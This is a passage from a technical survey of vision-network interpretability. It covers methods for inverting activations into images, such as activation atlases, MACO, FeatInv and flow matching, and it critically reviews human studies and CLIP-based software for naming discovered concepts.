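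| Method | Error in pixels | Error in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a penalty (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixels alone | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder with the added terms | 55% | 48% |

The blurry average is closest to the original in pixels, but its activations are nearly as far from the original's as those of an unrelated photo. It resembles the grey patch in the toy example, which has none of the contrast it should represent.

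Using the pixel and adversarial terms without comparing activations produced sharp pictures that did not show the objects in the original photo. Any natural-looking image that roughly matched the blur could satisfy those two terms.

### Activation atlases

Inverting one photo at a time shows little of what a layer represents. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped a whole layer. They ran a million ImageNet photos through GoogLeNet and took the activation vector at one random position in each. The UMAP algorithm arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones were mostly close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell and inverted each average into a small picture, or icon.

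In a middle layer, the icons in one corner look like animal heads. The icons further down look like fur, then legs standing on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. The atlas can also show only the activations that matter for one class. For "fireboat", the relevant icons in one layer look like windows, cranes and water.

Some icons led to predictions that Carter and colleagues could test. One that contributed to "great white shark" looked to them like both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums. When they pasted a baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, the classification changed to great white shark. They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photos each. The patches switched the classification to the intended class in about two out of five photos, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size.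 The researchers picked the examples and note that some icons have no such effect. Still, their guesses about the network's odd behavior were often right, which is better evidence than a picture's resemblance to something.

The icons are less reliable as a list of concepts. The grid lines are arbitrary, and Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in the averages. They kept the grid partly because the pictures they got from inverting k-means centres looked worse and were harder to interpret. But the clearest icons need not correspond to the most natural groups in the network's activations.

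### MACO and the frequencies of natural images

The search with a simple penalty works less well on larger, newer networks, where the images tend to fill with fine, repetitive patterns that activate the network strongly but mean nothing to people. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO to prevent this.

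Any image can be written as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. When the researchers used an older method on a vision transformer, the images had far more energy in the fine waves than photos do. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and searches only for the phases:

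x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves to make an image. The method varies the phases because experiments on human vision found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. At each step, it also crops the image at random and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on a precise arrangement of pixels.

MACO can be used for feature visualization or inversion, depending on what the search maximizes. For inversion, it maximizes the similarity between the image's activations and the target activations. In the MACO paper, Fel and colleagues also used it to picture concepts that CRAFT had found in a ResNet50, and showed each picture beside crops of real photos that most activated the concept.

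Other researchers had already obtained realistic pictures from large networks by searching only among an image generator's outputs. Fel and colleagues objected that this makes it impossible to tell what came from the network and what came from the generator. MACO's prior (its built-in assumptions about what images look like) is much weaker. It includes the usual strength of each wave but nothing about birds or tyres, so a recognisable beak in a MACO picture is unlikely to come from the prior.

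Even a weak prior restricts what the pictures can show. When the researchers removed the cropping and the noise, the pictures raised the target class's score to about 12 instead of 5, but they were less like photos by an automatic measure. A network may also rely on patterns that are rare in natural images, such as a fine texture left by a camera. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing such features may require images with unnatural frequencies, which MACO rules out.

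### FeatInv and the diffusion prior

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a strong prior instead. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The method uses a small version of Stable Diffusion, which normally makes images from text, and adds a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of the generator that accepts an extra input.

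The original generator stays frozen. The ControlNet receives the activations and adds its outputs to the generator's own at several layers. The connections between them start at zero, so the generator works unchanged when training begins. In a ResNet50, the activations just before the final pooling layer form a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels. FeatInv stretches the grid to 32 × 32, and a small network converts it into a form that the generator can use. The text prompt is always the same, a request only for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same activations.

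The researchers trained one such model for each of three classifiers, which were ResNet50, a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer (SwinV2). They then reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photos, passed the reconstructions back through the corresponding classifier, and used cosine similarity to compare the activations at each position with those of the original photo. The top-5 match is the share of pictures for which the classifier's top prediction for the original photo is among its five highest-ranked predictions for the reconstruction. In a separate version, FeatInv received only pooled activations, which are averages over all positions.

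| Classifier | Activations | Cosine similarity | Top-5 match | Top-1 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | spatial | 0.40 | 87% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | spatial | 0.61 | 94% | 76% |
| SwinV2 | spatial | 0.57 | 95% | 81% |
| ResNet50 | pooled | 0.09 | 47% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 42% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 47% | 23% |

Pictures made from the spatial activations of ConvNeXt or SwinV2 often resemble the original down to colours and small details. Those from ResNet50 usually have the right content and layout, but their colours and textures are less accurate. Neukirch and colleagues consider the pictures from pooled activations too unreliable for studying a network.

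The pooled activations still determine the predicted class, because these classifiers themselves average over positions before choosing one. The pooled results were poor because the generator failed to turn those activations into a picture that the classifier recognised. A poor inversion may therefore reflect a weak inverter rather than information missing from the activations.

The top-5 match of 94% is also less impressive than it seems. Neukirch and colleagues used the same generator to draw every class from a text description, without any activations, and ConvNeXt put the right class among its top five for 92% of those pictures. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the 92% is measured against the intended class and the 94% against the classifier's guess for a photo. But a decent generic picture of the right animal evidently scores almost as well as a faithful inversion.

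The test across classifiers by Neukirch and colleagues supports the same conclusion. ResNet50's top-5 match was 87% for pictures made from its own activations and 94% for pictures made from SwinV2's. Neukirch and colleagues see the good results across networks as a sign of robustness, but these results also mean that a high match doesn't prove that a picture shows anything specific to the network under study. Cosine similarity is a stricter test, and even the best result, 0.61, corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees between the activation vectors.

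The prior contributes more to the picture when the activations provide less information. The guidance scale controls how strongly the text prompt steers the generator. The most realistic pictures needed a scale of 1.75 with spatial activations but 8 with pooled ones, which otherwise gave unnatural-looking images.

### Flow matching

*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) considers devices that send a network's activations to a server instead of the image. The goal is to recover images from these activations that people and other vision models can use. As in the toy example, the activations do not determine all the detail, so the method has to generate some of it.

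A diffusion model such as FeatInv's starts from noise unrelated to the activations. Perera and colleagues instead start by predicting the average of the images that fit the activations, as a squared-error decoder does, and how those images vary around that average. They draw a random starting point from this range. They then use flow matching, in which a network learns the direction to move at each moment, to turn the starting point into a realistic image, with the activations guiding every step.

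The predicted variation includes how neighbouring values vary together. In the toy example, the average is (2,2) and one pixel must be darker when the other is brighter, so (3,1) is a sensible starting point. A method that varied each pixel independently could just as well start at (3,3), whose sum is 6 rather than 4. In the experiments, this refinement improved the results only slightly.

Perera and colleagues retrained FeatInv and several other methods under the same conditions and compared them with their own method on five networks. FeatInv scored best on every network on an automatic rating of image quality that ignores the original photo. But when they passed the pictures back through ConvNeXt, the activations from FeatInv's pictures were 0.073 away from the target activations, compared with 0.052 for their own method. On a measure of visible difference from the original photo, where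 lower is better, FeatInv scored 0.346 and their method 0.171. The pictures rated highest for quality were not the most accurate, which is a problem if people judge an inversion by its looks.

### Turning a concept down

So far, the activations came from whole photos or averages. To see what a single concept contributes, Neukirch and colleagues developed FeatInv-Viz, which weakens the concept and compares the pictures before and after. They took the concepts from MCD and used its division of the activation vector φ into concept parts. For concept c, the edited vector is

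φ′ = φ − 0.75φ_c

so that 25% of the concept remains and everything else stays the same. FeatInv then makes a picture from φ and another from φ′ with the same starting noise. The researchers measure how much each pixel's colour changed, repeat this with five different noise patterns and take the median for each pixel. The result is a map of the places that depend on the concept.

Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that strengthening can produce activations larger than any in FeatInv's training data.

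In one example, the researchers divided ConvNeXt's activations for the indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, into three concepts and made maps for four photos. One concept mainly affected the sky or background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. These descriptions of the maps are the researchers' own.

The maps are much finer than those made the usual way, by stretching a coarse activation grid over the photo. But some of that precision must come from the generator, which has learned from many photos where a bird ends and the sky begins. The outline of the breast can be sharp in the map even if the network's own representation of it is vague. To see how specific the maps are, one could weaken a random subspace of the same size. If that changed the bird just as much, we would learn little about the concept from the map.

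Like a heatmap, such a map shows where a concept matters but not what it means. The head and breast of an indigo bunting are blue, feathered, roundish and part of a bird. Weakening a concept for any of these properties could change the same pixels. Four photos of one species can't show which property the concept represents, but photos of a blue car or a brown sparrow could.

### What a picture is evidence for

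Inferring a concept's meaning from an inverted picture can fail in several ways, even if the picture is clear. For example, someone who sees a bird will naturally conclude that the concept means "bird", but this may be wrong.

One possible explanation is that the bird came from the prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox fed their decoder random activation vectors, choosing each number independently. In activations from real photos, the numbers are never independent. This was in effect a negative control, and the decoder did not pass it cleanly, because the pictures from the fully connected layers still looked somewhat realistic even though the activations represented nothing. Modern generators are much better at producing realistic images, so realism should be even weaker evidence of what the activations represent.

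*MIMIC* (Jain and Stergiou, 2025) shows how much of an inverted image's realism can come from terms added to the search. Jain and Stergiou inverted vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, by searching for an image that makes the model produce a chosen word. They compared the results with real photos using a standard distance between sets of images, where lower means more realistic. For a model built on LLaMA3-8B, images optimized only to produce the word scored 422. Adding a term that matched the statistics of the model's internal activations lowered the score to 317, and adding several penalties on unnatural images lowered it further to 178.

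The activation statistics came from real images of the target. Jain and Stergiou suggest that the sports jerseys in their pictures for "rugby ball" show an association the model has learned. That may be true, but photos of rugby balls often include players, so the jerseys could also have come from the statistics.

Another difficulty is that a concept vector may not match any real image. A cluster centre is an average, and a concept direction leaves out everything else that a photo would contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox activated a single class unit in AlexNet's last layer and set all the others to zero, the pictures looked like a rough average of the class, and only some were interpretable.

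Neukirch and colleagues blended the activations of two photos in different proportions, inverted each blend and measured how well the resulting picture's activations matched it. The match was best for the unmixed photos and typically worst for equal mixtures. They took this as a sign that averaging two sets of activations does not generally produce something meaningful to invert. Some blends did work reasonably well, with a bird from one photo appearing in the landscape of the other.

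Curved families of features would explain why averages can fail. If a network arranged head angles around a loop, the average of a left and a right profile would lie inside the loop, away from the activations of any actual head. A generator trained on photos would probably still draw a normal head, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect a problem. Neukirch and colleagues therefore call for a way to detect activations that their model can't handle.

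Passing the picture back through the network is a partial check. A large mismatch between the resulting activations and the target, as with the equal mixtures, suggests that the picture doesn't represent the target. A small mismatch is less conclusive, because Mahendran and Vedaldi's least natural images matched very well. A picture that strongly activates a unit can also be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary photos.

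Pictures of single channels raise a different problem because they may show too much. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, inverted individual channels in the deep layers of four convolutional networks. The pictures retained the whole scene, where most people would expect a single part such as a beak, and differed in texture, colour and emphasis. Some of the scene may come from the method. Shu sends each channel's activation back through the network using derivatives computed for that photo, and these derivatives carry information about the photo that the channel itself may lack. Mahendran and Vedaldi had criticised an older method for relying on such extra information from intermediate layers.

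### Separating fixed detail from invented detail

The best reply to these objections is to make more than one picture. Rombach and colleagues built an inverter that does this. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them, first turns the image into a code that keeps nearly everything in the image. A second, reversible network then separates this code into a part that the classifier's activations determine and a part that they leave open. To make each picture, the researchers keep the activations fixed and choose the open part at random. Across many pictures, only what the activations discard should vary. In the toy example, the samples might be (4, 0), (1, 3) and (2.5, 1.5), in which both pixels vary but the sum is always 4.

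This works only if the inverter can produce different pictures from the same activation vector. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* explains that adding random noise to an ordinary decoder is not enough, because the training data contain only one image for each vector and nothing rewards the decoder for producing several. FeatInv and the method of Perera and colleagues can both produce multiple pictures. The Perera method also computes a map of how uncertain each part of the image is. It uses the map to guide generation, but the map could also show viewers which areas to distrust.

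Differences between pictures generated from the same activations are stronger evidence than similarities. If a bird is blue in one picture and brown in another, and both pictures match the activations, then the activations do not determine its colour. If the grass is green in every picture, the activations may encode the colour, or the generator may have learned that grass is green. Pictures generated from unrelated activations would help to distinguish these explanations. If the grass is green in those too, its colour is not evidence about the concept.

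A simpler safeguard is to show real crops beside the generated picture, as Fel and colleagues did with MACO and CRAFT. Crops contain no invented detail, so if the generated picture has eyes but none of the crops do, the eyes are suspect. The generated picture also helps the viewer interpret the crops, which contain many things unrelated to the concept, because a search for the concept alone is less likely to reproduce those things. When the crops and the generated picture share a property, it is unlikely to come from the prior. But they may share several properties, such as blue, feathers and a beak, and the viewer still has to decide which of these to include in the concept's name.

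## What people call the discovered concepts

Since 2018, a handful of studies have tested whether people have a word for a discovered concept by showing it to them and asking. Most had a few dozen participants. Some let participants write any name, while others gave them a list of names to choose from or a single name to accept or reject. In some studies only about half of the participants used the same word, while in one nearly everyone accepted the label, and much of that difference comes from how the researchers asked the question.

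### Counting the words

In one test of ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people two sets of four image segments, one from a single ACE concept and the other selected at random from the same class. Participants had to pick the more meaningful set and describe it in one word. They picked the ACE concept 95.6% of the time. On average over 15 questions, 56% of participants described it with the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

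Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the concepts have consistent meanings across people. But 56% is the share of people who used the most popular word, and two randomly chosen people agree less often than that. Suppose 17 of 30 people write "wheel", 6 write "bike" and the other 7 write seven different words. The most common word has a share of 17/30, or 57%, and the top two have 77%, much like ACE's averages. If nᵢ people out of n give word i, the share of pairs who agree is

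Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / n(n − 1)

which here is (17 × 16 + 6 × 5) / (30 × 29), or 35%.

ACE's actual pair figure was probably somewhat higher than 35%, because agreement must have varied between concepts. A few concepts that nearly everyone gives the same name raise the figure more than a few concepts that people name differently lower it.

The share of the most common word shows how many people a published label would suit, while the pair figure shows how likely two analysts working separately are to write the same label. The latter matters when every research group names its own concepts. The pair figure is also easier to compare across studies of different sizes. If five people give five different words, the most common word still has a share of 20%, although no two people agree.

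Both measures depend on which answers count as the same. For one ACE concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If we treat these as different names, 46% of pairs of people agree, assuming the other three people all wrote different things. If we accept "face" and "person" as compatible, the figure rises to 81%.

Some later studies avoid such decisions by using software to turn each description into a vector and averaging the cosine similarities between different people's descriptions. "Tyre" and "wheel" then get partial credit. However, the result is not a share of people and has no obvious zero point. Even descriptions of different parts of the same bird will be fairly similar, so the average is only meaningful when compared with the similarity between descriptions of different concepts.

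### Similar pictures, different names

ACE's groups look coherent to people, so jumbled groups don't explain the modest agreement on names. In another test, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six images at a time, five of which shared a concept, and asked them to pick out the sixth. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. The difference is only 0.3 of a question out of 15, so the test was probably too easy to show which kind of concept was more coherent.

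To find an intruder, a person only has to notice that five pictures share something the sixth lacks, but naming the concept also requires deciding which shared property to mention and how broadly to describe it. Given five crops from the sides of zebras, one person might say "animal" and another "zebra", which is more specific. Others might name the part, "flank", or the texture, "stripes". All of these words fit every crop, so people could find every intruder and still disagree completely about the name.

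When a participant correctly spots the intruder, their answer does not show which property they had in mind. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, also used intruder tests, and they point out that the answer to one of their sample questions can be justified in two ways, because the intruder is both the only bird in the set and the only animal with a black coat. Some of their discovered concepts are similarly ambiguous. In a dataset of small photos of animals and vehicles, one concept seemed to them to be animals or objects on a dark background, and another to be animals on a light background. Someone who ignores backgrounds might call both "animals".

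*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the best evidence on how names diverge, because participants formed the groups as well as naming them. The researchers started with a classifier for bird species. For each of 12 species, they trained a small extra network to compress 4,096 of the classifier's internal numbers into five features and reproduce the species' score from them, with almost no loss of accuracy. They then made a map for each important feature in each photo, highlighting the region that activated it. The important features were the smallest set that made up 90% of the positive evidence for the species.

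This gave about 1,500 maps from 691 photos. Five annotators saw all the maps for one species together, with no indication of which feature each came from. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups, and left out any they could not place.

For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photo or an unclear piece of background. Others made sense to an annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group. As a result, most annotators had names for all the important features in fewer than half of the photos. Requiring annotators to name every map would hide this, because people can usually think of something to write.

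Among the maps they named, the annotators agreed more on which ones belonged together than on what to call them. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two annotators at a time and matched each group from one with at most one group from the other. On average, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matched groups. The figure rose to 91% when one broad group could match several narrower ones, which means much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the maps.

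When groups matched one-to-one, their names were equivalent for only 57% of the maps. Multiplying 78% by 57% suggests that two annotators put a map into corresponding groups with equivalent names about 44% of the time. The share with equivalent names ranged from 98% for the red-winged blackbird to 30% for the green-tailed towhee.

When one name only had to cover part of the other, 98% of the maps had compatible names. By this standard, "wing" is compatible with both "open wing" and "wing and eye". Contradictory names, such as "tail" and "wing", were rare. This suggests that people were looking at roughly the same thing. The agreement is less reassuring if the name is supposed to explain a decision, because a classifier that relies on the wing alone will behave differently from one that also relies on the eye.

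In one of the study's examples, the black-capped vireo, one annotator's names made "eye" the whole explanation for 88% of the photos. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues note that a reader might then doubt the classifier, or might conclude that the eye is enough to identify this species. But in another example, one annotator used "eye" for maps that another divided among "eye", "head" and "head and wing". Some annotators may have named only the brightest spot on a map, while others included the dimmer areas around it. An annotator's habits could therefore determine whether the classifier seems to depend on the eye alone.

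The groups corresponded only loosely to the network's features. On average, about two thirds of the maps in a named group came from the group's most common feature. Only about half of a feature's maps belonged to its most common group, so one feature often received several names.

Even the two-thirds figure is less impressive than it seems, because most species had only two or three important features. For the northern fulmar, the 60 photos produced 73 maps. If one feature was important in every photo, it produced 60 of those maps, or 82%, and random groups would have scored about that well, compared with the 90% that the annotators' groups scored.

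### Choosing from a list

A fixed list of names removes differences in wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, used one to test BotCL, a classifier that learns its concepts during training and decides on a class using only how strongly each concept is present. Participants looked at images with the region for one concept highlighted and selected phrases that described it, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. Twenty participants judged each concept from a dataset of handwritten digits, and 30 judged each concept from a dataset of birds.

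The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them". Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that match exactly. Overlap measures how similar the answers are for different concepts, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on regions they had annotated themselves and on random scribbles.

| Dataset | Highlighted regions | Discovery rate | Consistency | Overlap |
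|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | researchers' annotations | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Digits | BotCL | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Digits | random scribbles | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Birds | researchers' annotations | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Birds | BotCL | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Birds | random scribbles | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

These comparisons make the study more informative than most. People agreed only slightly more often about regions that the researchers had chosen to be meaningful than about the bird concepts, whose consistency of 0.53 would look mediocre on its own. If scribbles are set at 0% and annotations at 100%, BotCL scores 84% for birds and 62% for digits, although its raw score is higher for digits.

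The scribbles also show how much agreement can arise without a real concept. About 79% of the answers for the bird scribbles were "None of them". Those answers alone would make more than 60% of the pairs of answers match, so the consistency score evidently excludes them. The score was still 0.20, perhaps because people who guess from a short list tend to pick the same few phrases. The overlap scores for birds are nearly useless, since even the researchers' own annotations scored little higher than the scribbles.

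A list can also lack the right name. One of BotCL's digit concepts seemed to represent the absence of the stroke that would close the circle at the top of a 7. When Wang and colleagues switched the concept off and had the model redraw the digit, a circle appeared and the 7 looked more like a 9. A list of visible parts would not include a missing stroke, while a person writing freely could describe one, though they might not think of it.

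Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, studied photos of cats and dogs. They defined a concept as a group of channels that respond most strongly at the same places across many photos. To display a concept, they covered parts of each photo in turn and brightened the parts that mattered most to its channels. They showed 12 concepts, six from each of two networks, to 24 people in Brazil and France, 11 of whom were computer experts. Participants chose which of 13 animal parts the bright regions showed, answering separately for cats and dogs.

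For each concept, one or two parts received most of the votes, and the computer experts and the other participants gave similar answers. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues present this as agreement about the concepts. However, this standard is lenient, because two parts could together receive most of the votes even if neither received a majority on its own.

People also often gave the same concept different names for cats and dogs. They called one group of channels "eye" for cats and "muzzle" and "paws" for dogs. They called another "ear" for cats but "muzzle" and "eye" for dogs. A third group highlighted mostly background in the cat photos and the eyes in the dog photos. If the researchers had shown only dogs, people might have agreed on a name that would be wrong for half the data.

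Part of the explanation may be the definition of a concept, since channels that respond at the same place need not respond to the same thing. It may also matter that people judged whole sets of pictures, because they can agree that a set is mostly about eyes and ignore the pictures that don't fit. In a separate test, 12 people labelled the highlighted part of individual photos, with ten photos for each of ten concepts. The most common label for a concept usually covered between 30% and 70% of its photos.

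The study took its pictures from a ranking of 512 photos, starting at position 100, while most of the others showed the strongest examples. This is a clear advantage, because names based on lower-ranked pictures are more likely to hold for ordinary photos. It may also partly explain the less tidy results.

### Accepting a given name

People agree most readily when they only have to approve a label. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in Inception-V3 that respond to several unrelated things. For each neuron, they clustered the images that activated it most strongly and took each cluster's average activation vector as a concept. One neuron produced separate concepts for apples and sports scenes.

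Eight people, three of them experts in the field, evaluated the concepts. They found every intruder image, but the intruders came from another concept of the same neuron, and a sports scene among apples, for example, is easy to spot. They also judged whether the labels on four sets of images were suitable, and approved the label in 31 of 32 cases (97%). The one objection came from an expert, who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

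Most of the people who accepted "curvy" would probably have accepted "sinusoidal" too, and perhaps "wavy" or "pattern". Their approval means only that the label is not obviously wrong for the pictures shown, not that they would have thought of it themselves or that it is better than a broader or narrower one. The study could not measure how selective people are because it included no labels that were deliberately too broad or wrong.

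O'Mahony and colleagues also asked participants to name two other concepts in their own words. They showed the answers as a word cloud and gave no measure of agreement, so the two formats can't be compared directly.

Free naming is the only format that shows whether a concept brings the same word to mind without help. It can also turn up names the researchers had not considered, though it counts harmless differences in wording as disagreement. Choosing from a list removes those differences, but it sets the level of description in advance and makes accidental agreement more likely. Approval is a reasonable final check on a label already chosen. The formats could work well in sequence, with one group writing names and a second group choosing among them for new pictures, including pictures that barely activate the concept.

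### Telling similar concepts apart

A name also has to distinguish its concept from the others in the same explanation. Grobrügge and colleagues tested this with harder comparisons than those in an intruder test. They were evaluating HU-MCD, a version of MCD designed to produce concepts that are easier for people to understand.

MCD takes its activation vectors from a coarse grid of positions, so its highlighted regions look like blocks that may cut across objects. HU-MCD runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines the objects and parts in a photo, and keeps the finest division in which each segment covers at least 1% of the image. HU-MCD then uses MCD's clustering method to group the segments by their activations in the classifier. The average number of segments per photo determines the number of groups. The remaining steps are the same as in MCD.

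Segments have irregular shapes, but a convolutional network takes a full rectangle as input. ACE fills the rest of the rectangle with grey. HU-MCD instead passes the segment's outline through the network along with the photo and discards values that depend only on the area outside the outline. The first layer still processes the whole photo, so a narrow band around the segment also affects the result. Without that band, the method would blur the edges of small segments, and a tyre could lose its shape.

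The 41 participants matched highlighted regions to one of five concepts from the same class, each represented by ten examples. They answered five questions for each of HU-MCD, ACE and MCD. They could pick no concept, or up to three if they were unsure. They also marked which of the five concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The results exclude anyone who scored below 20%.

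| Method | Correct choices | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable with a unique description | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

With MCD, two people's descriptions of the same concept were barely more similar than descriptions of two different concepts that looked alike. HU-MCD had the largest gap between the two similarity scores, but participants could not recognise even its concepts about a third of the time.

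ACE's result is surprising next to the 99% that Ghorbani and colleagues reported for their intruder test. The results differ partly because ACE can return near-duplicates, such as its three ocean concepts. If all three are among the five candidates and the highlighted region shows calm water, someone who just sees "ocean" has a one in three chance of choosing correctly. In an intruder test, the same person would find a ship among five patches of calm water every time, and they would also agree with everyone else on the concept's name.

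Duplicates can't fully explain ACE's low score. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only recognisable concepts with a unique description, ACE's score fell by about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for MCD and 6 for HU-MCD. The larger problem for ACE was that more than half of its concepts were unrecognisable to people.

This may be consistent with Ghorbani and colleagues' study, in which participants found ACE's concepts more meaningful in 95.6% of choices, because those participants were only comparing the concepts with random image segments. A participant could find four blurry patches of brown fur more meaningful than four random pieces of a photo and still not recognise them as anything in particular. The two studies also used different networks and participants, and neither tested how much this mattered.

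A similar reversal occurred with BotCL. In the study by De Santis and colleagues, 72 people each answered 18 questions, half about BotCL and half about LCBM, the researchers' own method. Both methods learn concepts while training a classifier, but LCBM represents each concept with a vector rather than a single number. Participants looked for an image that didn't belong, chose another image to complete a set of four, or named a set in one or two words. They could write "no pattern" if they couldn't name it.

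LCBM did better on all three tasks, by up to 25 percentage points on finding intruders and up to 64 on completing the set. The similarity of the names people gave the concepts was up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest differences, so the typical advantage was smaller.

In the earlier bird study, BotCL came close to the researchers' own annotations, but participants there saw highlighted regions. De Santis and colleagues apparently showed whole images, which makes it hard to see that a concept concerns only a wing or a beak. BotCL was also a weaker classifier in their experiments. On a dataset with 200 classes and only 30 concepts to distinguish them, its better version classified 34% of the images correctly with one of the two base networks, compared with 58% for LCBM. Its concepts may have been poor because training went badly. In both this study and the one on HU-MCD, the researchers'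 own method did best, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

People can complete a set without having a word for the concept. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020) uses this as its main test of whether people can learn a machine-discovered concept from examples, and treats whether the concept can be described as a separate question. The approach has a precedent in cognitive science, where participants saw examples of an unfamiliar word and estimated how likely it was to apply to a new picture. Such a test would be fairer to concepts like the shimmering column of sunlight on water, which most people could learn to recognize but would struggle to name.

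### Where HU-MCD's outlines come from

HU-MCD's better results don't necessarily mean that the classifier's concepts are closer to human ones than earlier methods suggested. SAM learned from outlines that people had annotated, and Grobrügge and colleagues say this is why its segments are easy to interpret. The classifier only determines how the segments are grouped. SAM is partly why each segment is a recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a head.

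SAM also limits which concepts the method can find. If the classifier responds to the boundary between a wing and the sky, or to a texture that covers half of an object, no single segment will match that feature. The feature may end up in the residual subspace, which participants never see. People would then find the displayed concepts easy to name partly because the method had excluded concepts that are harder to name.

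The concepts can still be useful. For the tailed frog, HU-MCD found a concept consisting of human hands, presumably because people often hold these frogs in photos. Few people would think to look for hands in a frog classifier, and a clean outline makes them easy to recognise. For someone looking for unwanted associations in a model, it may not matter that the outline came from outside that model.

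The study can't show whether the classifier divides up images as people do, because HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segments, its treatment of the area around them, its clustering and its number of concepts. Running ACE with SAM's segments would show how much the outlines contribute. A second test could group the same segments by the activations of an untrained network. If people could match and name those groups almost as well, most of the agreement would come from SAM and from simple similarities in colour and texture, and little from anything the classifier had learned.

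## Names assigned by software

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of latents for one layer, and each new training run produces a new set. In *INSIGHT*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) paid people 10 cents per concept named. At that rate, five answers for each of their 8,192 latents would have cost about $4,100. A research group might pay this once, but probably not for every layer, random seed and dictionary size. Software therefore does most of the naming, usually with help from CLIP.

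### Matching a unit with a word

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) names a unit by comparing two sets of scores for the same images. It needs a probe dataset, meaning the images used to decide what the unit responds to, and a list of candidate words. CLIP first scores every image against every word, which gives a table P with one row per image and one column per word. The network under study then processes the same images, and the program records the unit's activation for each one, averaged over all positions. If q is the list of these activations and P_m is the column for word m, the unit's name is

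argmax_m sim(P_m, q)

which is the word whose scores rise and fall most like the unit's activations.

There are several ways to define the similarity. Ordinary correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is enough for a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a unit responds to licence plates, and the program has four images and three words:

| Image | Unit's activation | CLIP score for "car" | CLIP score for "street" | CLIP score for "dog" |
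|---|---|---|---|---|
| car from behind | 8 | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| car from the front | 6 | 27 | 18 | 15 |
| dog on grass | 0 | 15 | 13 | 29 |
| busy street | 2 | 22 | 29 | 14 |
| Correlation with the unit | | 0.95 | 0.08 | −0.72 |

The program labels the unit "car". If we add an image of a car seen from the side, with no plate in view, the unit's activation is 0, and CLIP gives the image scores of 28 for "car", 21 for "street" and 14 for "dog". The correlation for "car" drops to 0.56, but the program still chooses "car" because the other words have even lower correlations. If the list had not included "car", the program would have labeled the unit "street", despite a correlation near zero.

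Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) point out in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* that CLIP-Dissect can make this mistake with licence plates because it scores whole images. Their version uses a variant of CLIP that scores each patch separately, and compares those scores with the unit's activation at the same location.

They tested both programs on 40 kinds of object part that people had outlined in photos. The outlines served as perfect units, such as one active only on a car's side mirror. The programs chose from a list of the 40 part names and 11 broader categories, such as "car". The patch-by-patch version named 18 parts correctly and gave the name of the whole object for 8 others. CLIP-Dissect named 15 correctly and gave the name of the whole object for 11. Some of the other errors may have been near misses. Still, both programs were wrong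 more than half the time, even though the units were perfect and the right name was always on the list.

Naming does not always require probe images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on the output of CLIP's own image network. The direction p of each latent then lies in the same space as CLIP's vectors for words. Writing T(v) for the vector of word v, they chose the name

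argmax_v cos(p, T(v))

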